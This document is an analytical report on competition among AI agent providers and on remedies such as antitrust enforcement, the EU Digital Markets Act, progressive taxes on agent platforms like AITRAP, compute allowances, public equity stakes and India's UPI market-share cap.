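The ranking of suppliers has also changed. OpenAI clearly led in model performance in early 2023, but Google and Anthropic then caught up. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026, and Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent.

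Some of this movement had nothing to do with capability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, linked Claude's rise to anger over OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Huang, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, and ChatGPT has led every day since, but by a smaller margin than before. The episode shows that many users can leave quickly when they have a reason to.

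Huang attributes part of Gemini's growth to its integration into Android. If so, ChatGPT's lower share partly reflects Google's strength in another market. The HHI would fall whether the challenger grows because it is a default or because it is better, but users gain less in the first case.

### When an agent becomes the way into other markets

A provider can also gain power over markets where it sells nothing. ChatGPT users can already play music on Spotify or use Booking.com without leaving the conversation. The Autorité de la concurrence calls this "platformisation". If most buyers reach sellers through two or three assistants, the companies that provide those assistants can influence which sellers get the sales.

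To see which websites assistants rely on, the authority asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport through their APIs. It then asked 200 follow-up questions about specific offers and prices for the electronics and appliances, and recorded the sources behind the answers.

ChatGPT used the discussion site Reddit for 87 percent of the initial questions and 49 percent of the follow-ups. Gemini relied on price-comparison sites for the follow-ups, above all Idealo, which appeared in 87 percent of its answers. The range of sources also depended on the product:

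| Topic | Questions | Websites cited by ChatGPT | Websites cited by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100 | 42 | 112 |
| Hotels | 50 | 152 | 276 |

A seller's visibility can therefore depend on which assistant its customers use. The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant. They are also counts of sources rather than purchases, and a few websites can supply most of the answers even when the list of sources is long.

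The authority is most concerned about three possible consequences. Websites may lose the visits that pay for their content if users get everything from a single answer. Providers may favour their own services or their partners', which is hard to detect when an assistant shows only a few offers and doesn't explain its choice. And companies that already dominate another product, such as office software, may include an agent at no extra charge until rivals give up, then raise the price.

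These are mostly risks rather than observed harms. AI assistants send French shopping sites less than 5 percent of their traffic, though some companies told the authority that the share could approach 25 percent by 2030. No agent in France could complete a purchase on its own when the opinion appeared.

### What the authority recommends

The opinion ends with six recommendations:

1. Governments should apply existing law fully, try guidelines before new rules, and make any new rules at the European level.
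2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent developers, users' freedom to replace a default agent, and the criteria by which agents rank services.
3. Agent developers should have fair access to distribution channels. The European Commission should consider whether the cloud marketplaces that sell AI models need the special obligations that EU law places on the largest platforms.
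4. Public bodies should help users compare agents, and should test the agents themselves.
5. Companies should let rival agents work with their services, and let users move to another agent without losing significant information or functions.
6. The technical standards for shopping by agent should be open, so that no dominant company controls them.

These measures are meant to let customers leave a provider and let rivals reach those customers, which suits a market where the leading companies still overtake one another. None of them would limit a provider's share or break up a company, and they would do less about the cost of computing power, which also favours large companies. In a press release, *AI agents*, the authority adds that the opinion doesn't prejudge any future enforcement.

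The fifth recommendation addresses switching costs most directly, but it relies on companies acting voluntarily. Every provider benefits from making data easy to bring in and hard to take out, so without a legal duty, providers may make only importing easy.

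## Antitrust as a brake

The French authority can only recommend most of these changes, whereas competition law, which Americans call antitrust, can compel companies to change. It restricts mergers, agreements between competitors, and conduct by which a powerful company shuts out its rivals, but it doesn't restrict growth.

In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court considered a group of companies with 87 percent of the American market for centrally monitored burglar and fire alarms. The Court held that a monopolist breaks the law only if it deliberately acquired or kept its power by means other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell lost because it had bought rivals and made agreements that restricted competition. Because the Court included "historic accident", an AI agent that wins by luck, like the last one left in the yard-sale model,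 is as safe from prosecution as one that wins by skill.

The European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position, but not dominance itself. In *Post Danmark* (2012), its highest court accepted that competition on the merits can drive less efficient companies out of a market. A dominant company can still break EU law by charging unfairly high prices, whereas a lawful American monopolist can generally charge what it likes.

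Antitrust law generally treats a thousand agents with one owner as a single competitor, so coordination among them doesn't count as conspiracy. If the agents of rival owners separately learn not to undercut each other, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

### When a merger is presumed harmful

The US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, which they kept when the administration changed in 2025, presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines, which it began to review in 2025, treat a merger as unlikely to cause concern if the HHI stays below 1,000. The same usually applies above 1,000 if the HHI rises by less than 250 points, or by less than 150 once it exceeds 2,000.

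A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. In the freelance market with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent, a merger of the two smallest competitors adds 200 points and takes the HHI to 2,850, so the American presumption applies. But a company with 46.4 percent of users, as ChatGPT had in May 2026, adds only 93 points if it buys a rival with 1 percent. The agencies can still object, for example because the rival might have grown, but they can't rely on the presumption.

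These thresholds apply only to mergers. In the replicator model, the leader took the HHI from 100 to 9,800 without buying anyone.

### Google's search monopoly and generative AI

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he barred exclusive contracts and required Google to share some of its search data with qualified rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement.

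Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app so that Google couldn't use them to win the market for AI assistants, even though the case wasn't about a monopoly in that market. AI companies can also qualify for the shared data. But generative AI was also a reason for restraint, because ChatGPT and its competitors were already attracting users and investment and might weaken Google's position without a break-up. A follow-up order in December 2025 limited default contracts for search and AI apps to one year.

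Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This is an example of the loop in which wealth buys further advantage. If defaults go to the highest bidder, a ban on exclusive contracts helps only rivals that can afford to bid.

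Google replies that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The DOJ and Google agree on that principle but disagree about whether paying to be the default search engine counts as competition on the merits. They jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the suit began (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

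Attempts to break up companies have fared worse than attempts to impose rules on their conduct. Judging by the headline of Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, a Virginia judge found it easy to decide against breaking up Google's advertising technology business. The article reports that all three American attempts to break up a large technology company have failed. Google must instead follow rules that limit how far it can favour its own advertising services.

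### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The European case most relevant to AI agents concerns access to WhatsApp. Meta provides an interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp, and AI companies used it to offer their assistants inside the app. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own, and the ban took full effect on January 15, 2026. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban.

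On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law, but such an order, called an interim measure, requires only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

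Italy's competition authority had already suspended Meta's terms as a precaution. It closed its case in June because the Commission had extended the European investigation to Italy, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported.

Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint is partly fair, since the order applies regardless of company size, but smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had relied on the same access. Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that their traffic strained its systems. The Commission rejected both points, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

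In its legal reasoning, the Commission relied on the fact that Meta had built the interface for other companies and had previously let these assistants use it. A platform that had never admitted rival agents would be harder to challenge, so owners of new platforms may decide it is safer to keep them closed from the start.

### Agents under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers, without requiring proof of abuse. The Commission normally presumes that a service is important enough to qualify if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own services above those of rivals, and they must let rivals' products work with their operating systems.

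The law covers search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and "virtual assistants", among other services, but doesn't mention AI agents. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, based on those requests, gives access to other services. An agent that books hotels seems to fit, while one that only writes code probably doesn't.

Bostoen and Krämer, in *AI Agents under the DMA*, warn that the owner of an operating system could shut out other companies' agents in favour of a preinstalled one, or that a powerful agent could become a gatekeeper itself. The DMA is better suited to the first danger because it already covers the operating systems concerned. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. To regulate an agent as a gatekeeper, the Commission would first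 have to fit it into one of the DMA's listed categories and designate the company that provides it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has begun to cover suppliers of computing power. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). More investigations into AI and cloud services may follow, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

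Designation doesn't guarantee compliance. The European consumer organisation BEUC sent the Commission evidence of possible breaches between June 2025 and June 2026. BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft probably still break the rules too often for consumers to get the full benefit. BEUC campaigns for stricter enforcement, and its assessment is not a ruling.

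### What earlier remedies changed

The best evidence that an antitrust remedy can change markets comes from the US government's case against AT&T, which owned the Bell System. The government sued in January 1949, accusing the company of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. A settlement in January 1956 did not break up the company, but it required AT&T to license its roughly 7,820 existing patents without royalties and largely confined Bell to telecommunications.

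*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later patents that cited Bell's with those that cited similar patents from other companies. Innovation building on Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. The study found no effect in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the network and bought from its own manufacturer.

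The difference suggests that requiring a leading owner of AI agents to license its models or data might help agents in other lines of work improve quickly. Its direct rivals would gain little if the owner also controlled the platform where clients hire agents, because a better agent still needs clients, just as Ethereum's block builders needed private transactions.

A remedy against Microsoft shows how little an antitrust order can achieve. In 2004 the European Commission required the company to sell a version of Windows without its media player, so that rival players could compete for a place on new computers. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions. By its own count in 2006, it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies of the version without the player in Europe, against more than 35 million of the ordinary one. Few customers will choose a product with a feature missing if it costs the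 same. An order to offer phones without a preinstalled agent could fail in the same way.

### Cases that take longer than markets

Even a well-designed remedy can arrive after the market has settled. The table compares the length of four cases with the growth of a hypothetical agent that starts with 1 percent of a market and gains 5 percent a week on its rivals. The European shopping case was about Google ranking its own price-comparison service above others.

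| Case | Start of case to first remedy | Time | Imaginary agent's share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents, US | January 1949 to January 1956 | 7 years | Over 99% |
| Google Shopping, EU | November 2010 to June 2017 | 6 years 7 months | Over 99% |
| Google search, US | October 2020 to September 2025 | 4 years 11 months | Over 99% |
| WhatsApp interim order, EU | December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 months | About 4% |

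Only the interim order came in time. Ribera (2026) explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the market "could have tipped" by the end of a normal investigation. But the Commission rarely issues interim orders, and its previous one was against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

The imaginary agent keeps its advantage throughout, but a real one might lose it. If rivals caught up quickly enough to stop its share at 2 percent, an antitrust authority would have nothing to remedy. After six months, the authority would see a share of 2 percent if rivals had caught up and 4 percent if they had not, and could hardly tell from those figures which agent was on its way to a monopoly. It would have to look at why rivals were failing to catch up.

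A market can also change so much that an antitrust case no longer fits it. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had failed to show that Meta still held a monopoly, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor. Supporters of quick intervention can argue that the case came years too late, though opponents can answer that competition solved the problem without it.

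### Whether to act before an agent becomes a gatekeeper

*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, makes the case for acting early. Colville (2026) sets out its argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. All the major AI companies have released personal agents since mid-2026, and they want one agent to replace the dozens of apps and websites people now use. Whoever controls that agent could charge merchants high commissions, steer buyers to advertisers, use personal data to set each customer's price, and influence which news people see.

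According to the report, today's large platforms will probably win this position because they can connect an agent to products people already use. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products tied to those companies' assistants. Colville argues that if users could easily change agents, the threat of losing them would restrain abuse. So the danger depends more on how hard it is to switch agents than on how good the leading agent is.

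That makes portable data, open interfaces and limits on tying more useful than a rule against large agents. An earlier paper from the same group, Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, proposes a different safeguard, which is for policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. This would limit what a market leader could do with its share, though it wouldn't reduce that share.

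The evidence for the forecast is mixed. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant even though OpenAI owned no phone operating system or office suite, which suggests that existing platforms don't determine which assistant wins. But they do seem to help, since Android has contributed to Gemini's growth since then.

Opponents of antitrust intervention argue that it can weaken the incentive to invest. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court described the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, as part of what attracts talent and investment. It warned that forcing a leading firm to share its advantages can reduce the incentive to build for both the firm and its rivals. If an agent's owner expects to have to share its best model with competitors, it has less reason to train one, and competitors have less reason to train their own.

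Antitrust rules could also target the wrong companies. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that lawmakers designed the DMA around the big technology platforms without AI in mind, so it could soon be out of date. The paper accepts that the old concerns, such as companies favouring their own services, remain important. But rules built around today's leaders could burden a company that is about to lose its lead anyway.

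Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor, gave the classic reason for waiting in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He argued that when a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, high prices attract new competitors who eventually correct the mistake, but competitors cannot undo a wrongful ban on a useful practice. Ribera draws the opposite conclusion from past digital markets, where dominant companies may have become too entrenched to challenge.

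Which of them is right about AI agents depends on how easily rivals can undo a lead. Falling prices and changes in providers' rankings favour waiting, but a lead based on ratings or exclusive access becomes harder to undo over time.

The harm from a mistaken order also matters, and it varies widely. The WhatsApp order requires Meta to return to terms it offered until January, so if the order turns out to be wrong, Meta will have lost some fees. An order to share a frontier model would be much harder to reverse, because rivals can't unlearn what they have copied. Early action is therefore easier to justify when it preserves existing access than when it divides up what the leader has built.

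### Ninety percent by quality alone

Suppose an owner's agents win 90 percent of a job market because clients find their work better. The owner has bought no rivals, signed no exclusive contracts and doesn't control the platform. The market's HHI is at least 8,100, and the owner's share is slightly larger than Grinnell's was, but the owner's position is lawful in both the US and the EU. The DMA probably doesn't apply either, because the owner sells its agents' work instead of connecting other businesses with customers.

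What the owner does next could change the answer:

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its prices | Lawful | Possibly an unfair price, but such cases are rare and hard to prove |
| Makes clients promise to use no other agents | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Buys a rival with 5% of the market, adding 900 points to the HHI | Presumed harmful | Likely to face an objection |
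| Keeps its data from rivals | Usually lawful | Usually lawful unless rivals can't compete without the data |
| Sells below cost until rivals leave | Unlawful if it is likely to recover the losses later | Can be unlawful even if it isn't |

Switching costs and ratings can also preserve much of the owner's lead after its agents stop being the best. Neither is in itself an act of exclusion, so an authority would have no violation to remedy unless the owner had deliberately made it hard to leave.

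Antitrust could stop this owner from blocking challengers, but it couldn't make clients choose them. If a government objected to the 90 percent share itself, it would need another policy, such as redistributing the owner's gains or capping its share.

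## Progressive redistribution among agents and their owners

Redistribution would let an owner with 90 percent of the jobs keep them, but would take part of its earnings and give that money to others. Evidence from real agent economies is scarce. AITRAP, a platform that launched in October 2026, appears to be the only such economy with a progressive tax and published data.

### The tax on AITRAP

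AITRAP has 22 agent accounts, called seats, which run on the main Chinese model families. The agents work on shared problems by adding to one another's reasoning, and earn credits for each piece they add. In *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei Zhenbing and Lei Chang describe nine days in which the platform grew to about 96,000 pieces.

Since October 19, each agent has paid tax on what it has earned since midnight:

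| Credits earned that day | Tax rate |
|---|---|
| First 200 | 25% |
| Next 200 | 50% |
| Above 400 | 75% |

An agent that earns 436 credits in a day owes 50 on the first 200, 100 on the next 200 and 27 on the last 36, or 177 in total.

The four leading agents' share of the platform's activity score fell from 97.2 percent on October 19 to 49.4 percent by October 25. The top ten still had at least 92 percent, so most of what the top four lost went to the next six in the ranking. The other twelve still shared 8 percent or less.

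This doesn't show that the tax worked, because the tax had just become less progressive. The earlier rates rose from 0 to 50, 95 and then 98 percent. Under the new rates, agents in the top band kept 25 of every 100 extra credits instead of 2, while the lowest earners paid a quarter instead of nothing. If the tax had been the main influence, the change should have helped the leaders.

Two days later the platform also raised the reward for merging lines of reasoning from 10 credits to 40, and the reward for reconstructing them from 10 to 50. It changed the method some agents used to pick their next task, which had favoured extending an existing line. Any of these changes could have spread activity more widely.

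The timing doesn't separate the effects of the two sets of changes. A top-4 share of 97.2 percent among 22 agents implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.79. By October 22, a day after the second set of changes, the Gini was 0.58, and it hardly changed afterwards. Most of the fall therefore happened in about three days that included both sets of changes. Lei and Lei call the result an association, not an effect of any one rule.

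The score also measures activity, not wealth, and seems to depend mostly on how often others build on an agent's work. One agent scored 7,782 with 8 pieces, while another scored 178 with 3,533 pieces. Lei Zhenbing built and runs the platform, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The deposited data include no snapshot for either the 97.2 or the 49.4 percent figure, so outsiders can't check them.

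### What the tax missed

AITRAP's tax is progressive, but the paper describes no payment of the revenue to poorer agents. The taxed agent gets back about 90 percent of the tax on a piece of work when another agent first builds on it (67 of 75 credits in one example). An agent in the top band whose work always attracts a follow-up therefore pays a net rate of about 8 percent instead of 75 percent.

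The tax also falls only on the agent that adds a piece. The creator of the earlier piece receives a fee of 10 percent of the reward, and Lei and Lei report that the creator's returns keep rising in proportion to the number of follow-ups, which reached about 5,960 for one piece. They suggest that this untaxed side of the market could explain why the top four lost their dominance while the top ten kept theirs, though their evidence is again the activity score rather than credits. But the problem could easily arise elsewhere. If a freelance platform taxed payments for jobs but not referral fees, a leading agent could win jobs, pass them on and collect the untaxed fees.

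The rewards AITRAP announced also differed from those it paid. It promised a "tenfold" reward for extending long lines of reasoning. The actual bonus was 180 credits, nine times the basic reward of 20, and an agent received it only if the extension met four conditions and if yet another agent later built on it. Of the 354 extensions that met the four conditions, 36 earned the bonus. The public rules page still listed the old rewards after the October 21 change.

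The tax passed a similar check, since all 382 tax records that Lei and Lei examined matched the bands. But to tell whether redistribution is happening, an auditor has to check the payments as well as the published schedule.

### One owner, several agents

An owner can avoid much of a progressive tax if the platform assesses each agent separately. With AITRAP's bands, an owner who earns 436 credits a day would owe:

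| Number of agents | Earned by each | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 436 | 177 |
| 2 | 218 | 118 |
| 4 | 109 | 109 |

With four agents, all the income falls in the lowest band. The saving from splitting income among agents grows with income. An owner who earns 10,000 credits a day owes 7,350 with one agent and 2,500 with fifty. Under the earlier schedule, which had a lowest rate of zero, an owner with enough agents would have owed no tax. Because the count restarts at midnight, an owner could also save tax by spreading income over several days.

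A fee for each registered agent would discourage splitting only if it were very high. At these rates, each extra agent can save a rich owner up to 150 credits a day. An honest owner whose only agent earns 200 credits keeps 150 after tax, so a daily fee of 150 would leave that owner with nothing.

The tax authority therefore has to know who owns each agent, so that it can add up the earnings of all of an owner's agents before it applies the rates. Identifiers for agents aren't enough. The ones Tomašev and colleagues describe let an agent prove it is the same one as before, but anyone can generate the simplest kind without registering, so one owner can have thousands of them.

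They also discuss proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human being is behind an account. Some systems rely on people who vouch for one another, while Worldcoin scans the iris. Proof of personhood would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but it wouldn't stop people from renting out their identities. It also doesn't help with companies, which can set up subsidiaries as easily as a person can open accounts, so the authority would need to know who ultimately controls each company. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal, which would give owners a strong reason to register.

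Identification conflicts with privacy. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend cryptographic proofs that make it hard to link an agent's deals over time. A progressive tax requires linking those deals, though perhaps only the tax authority would need to see the totals.

A flat tax with equal payments avoids part of the problem. Suppose one owner earns 100 and another earns 900, both pay 40 percent, and they split the revenue equally. The first ends with 260 and the second with 740. The result is progressive, but the second owner gains nothing by dividing its income among more agents, because they all pay the same rate. The authority has to identify only the people who claim a payment, who have good reason to come forward, whereas graduated rates would require it to find people who would rather hide.

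### Letting an AI system set the rates

The AI Economist, a Salesforce research project published between 2020 and 2022, used AI to search for good tax rates. Simulated agents gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a separate AI planner adjusted the tax to improve a combination of equality and productivity. The planner's tax rates scored 16 percent higher on that measure than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Even in this simple world, some agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

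Later projects replaced those agents with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the taxpayers had personas, such as entrepreneurs who dislike redistribution and public servants content with moderate rates. A language model set the rates for income brackets based on the American federal ones, and social welfare was about the same as under the Saez approach. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner produced the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's.

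These results apply more to taxing people than to taxing AI agents. The simulated taxpayers represent people, and the planners aim to improve a society's welfare, not to limit its richest member's market share. A planner for an agent market would have to expect owners to split their income among copies of their agents as soon as it raised the top rate. Frequent revisions would also make the rules harder to audit, and AITRAP's published rules went out of date after a single update.

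### Equal budgets in an agent currency

A platform could also give everyone the same purchasing power before the competition starts. Tomašev and colleagues base their version on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imagined auction, in which people with equal amounts of money bid for resources. Each user's agent would receive the same amount of a special currency and bid for computing power, data, tools and priority in the queue from a shared pool. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

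Suppose an auction gives two owners 100 tokens each. One needs quick answers and buys priority slots, while the other runs long jobs and buys cheap computing power at night. They end up with different things, but neither wants to swap. But the auction doesn't make their agents equally capable. If the first owner's agent gets twice as much work out of every token, that owner can still earn twice as much.

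Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and add that a more capable agent may also bid more cleverly. The auction would also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one to act for them. Fake identities would be even more valuable in the auction than under a tax, since each would bring a full budget.

Equal budgets at the start don't guarantee equality later, as the yard-sale model shows. The platform would have to issue new tokens regularly, and probably cancel unspent ones so that nobody could build up a permanent lead. It would also have to limit the exchange of tokens for ordinary money, or rich owners could buy everyone else's. Even then, rich owners could rent private computing power outside the pool.

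An expiry date might also stop agents from hoarding what they receive, as some did in the simulated town of *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*. The study chose recipients at random, so the result doesn't show how poor agents in particular would behave. But a grant can't help a weak agent catch up if the agent doesn't spend it.

### A baseline agent or a computing allowance

A government could give everyone a reasonably good agent, or enough computing power to run one. Project Deal suggests that people with weak agents might not notice that they need better ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related scheme in which communities divide shared computing power more fairly among their members by issuing currencies tied to it.

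An allowance guarantees a minimum amount of computing power but doesn't limit how much the richest owners can use. Suppose the richest owner has 100 times as much computing power as the allowance provides. If 1 percent more computing power makes an agent 0.3 percent more capable, the richest owner's agent is about four times as capable as one running on the allowance alone. If the gain is only 0.1 percent, it is about 1.6 times as capable. The allowance therefore narrows the gap most in markets where extra computing power brings little benefit, and it would do almost nothing in a race that pays only the fastest agent.

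If everyone received the same public agent, the company that supplied it would gain millions of users at once, and all those agents might choose the same sellers and make the same mistakes. Vouchers that people could spend with any provider would reduce these risks. But if people could sell their vouchers, the owners of the most profitable agents would probably buy them. The people who sold would have some money, but the computing power the vouchers paid for would be concentrated again.

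### A tax on computing power

A tax on computing power is harder to avoid by splitting one agent into many, because a thousand small agents need roughly as much computing power as one large agent doing the same work. Tax inspectors can also find a large data centre more easily than they can find the owner of a piece of software.

But a flat tax could strengthen the leader. If its agent uses one unit of computing power per job and a rival's agent uses two, a tax of $1 per unit adds $1 to the leader's cost and $2 to the rival's. In the cost-based replicator model, a wider gap makes the leader gain share faster. Dividing the revenue equally among owners would help the rival's owner, but the rival's agent would still cost more to run. Charging heavy users a higher rate would avoid this, but the authority would again have to know which agents belong to the same owner. Some providers might also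 move their computing abroad.

### Public shares in AI companies

The largest proposals concern the companies that supply the agents. On June 18, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest American AI companies and put what it collects into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

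OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give a much smaller share, 5 percent of their equity, to US public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If the companies in the Sanders bill gave 5 percent instead of 50, the same calculation would yield about $100 per person.

Even the smaller payment could be hard to sustain. The leading AI labs still don't make a profit, as the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* points out. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. Selling 5 percent of its remaining shares each year would leave it with less than half of its original shares after 14 years.

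Most of the objections concern political control. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that harm the public. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, fears that companies would spend more effort pleasing officials than customers. It also warns that politicians could influence what AI models produce, and that failing companies might expect a bailout. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

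Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which kinds of ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. If a government held shares without voting rights, the public would still receive money and officials would have less power over what the models produce, but the government would give up the control that Sanders wants.

Public ownership could also weaken competition. The American Action Forum objects that it blurs the line between regulators and market participants. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would gain little when one of them took customers from another, and it might earn more if they stopped undercutting each other. Even the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026).

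Shares in a company give the public part of its profits but don't move customers to rivals. Another part of the Sanders bill might move them, because it would make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google, for example, might no longer be able to promote Gemini through its ownership of Android.

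## Caps on market share

A share cap would limit the owner with 90 percent of the jobs, however it won them. India has tried to impose one on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a digital platform that lets people pay from their bank accounts through apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay. People can pay each other even if they use different apps. UPI handles more than 23 billion payments a month, almost 86 percent of India's digital transactions, according to Outlook Business.

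On November 5, 2020, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) announced a cap on each third-party app's share of payments on UPI, the network it runs, citing risks to the system. *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) limits each app to 30 percent of payments, measured over the previous three months. According to Mint, PhonePe and Google Pay together already handled nearly 80 percent. The rule took effect in January 2021, but existing apps above the limit had two years to comply. NPCI has yet to enforce it against PhonePe or Google Pay.

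### How the Indian cap would work

NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) defines an app's share as the number of payments its users send, divided by all UPI payments. Every payment counts equally, whatever the amount. Payments received don't count, so the cap doesn't limit how many shops an app can sign up. NPCI adds up the payments an app makes through all its partner banks, so the app can't lower its share by spreading customers among them.

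| App's share | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 25 to 27% | First warning |
| 27.1 to 30% | Second warning, and the app must show what it is doing to comply |
| Above 30% | The app must stop accepting new customers |

Existing customers can keep paying and move the app to a new phone. NPCI may grant an exemption of up to six months, during which the app can accept up to half of the people who try to join. If an app breaks the rule, NPCI can penalise it or block its new users from the central system.

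### Two postponements and perhaps a third

NPCI first extended the deadline in December 2022, to the end of 2024. Its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) cited UPI's great potential for growth and the need for other apps to reach more customers. In December 2024, NPCI extended the deadline by two more years and gave only "various factors" as the reason, Finextra reported.

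This was the second postponement, as Finextra and Telecomlive's *NPCI extends market cap deadline for UPI apps by two years* report. A PTI story in Telangana Today, *NPCI extends 30% volume cap deadline for UPI apps* (2025), calls it the third. PTI may have counted the first two years of grace as an extension, but they were part of the original rule.

The current deadline for meeting the limit is December 31, 2026. NPCI will probably postpone it again, though for a shorter time, according to people quoted in Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). As of November 30, it hadn't decided. It might also raise the limit. One of the people quoted doubted that even a 40 percent limit would satisfy PhonePe, which would still have to give up about 5 percentage points of market share.

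The decision partly depends on a fee that merchants would pay on large UPI transactions. Supporters expect the fee to give smaller apps money to attract customers, but the leading apps would collect it too. If fee income were proportional to the number of payments, PhonePe alone would receive about twice as much as all the apps outside the top two combined. India postponed the fee until after Diwali (VCCircle, *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali*, 2026), and it hadn't started by the end of November.

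### Why the leaders' share fell

The two leaders have lost ground even without enforcement. The figures for 2022 come from Outlook Business' *Why NPCI Has Failed To Break Google And PhonePe’s Duopoly In UPI* (2022), those for November 2024 from Telecomlive, and the rest from Business Standard:

| Month | PhonePe | Google Pay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| October 2024 | 47.7% | 37.4% | 85.1% |
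| November 2024 | 47.8% | 37.0% | 84.8% |
| October 2026 | 45.1% | 31.9% | 77.0% |

Between October 2024 and October 2026, the two apps' contribution to the HHI fell from about 3,670 to 3,050. If both had been at the 30 percent limit, it would have been 1,800.

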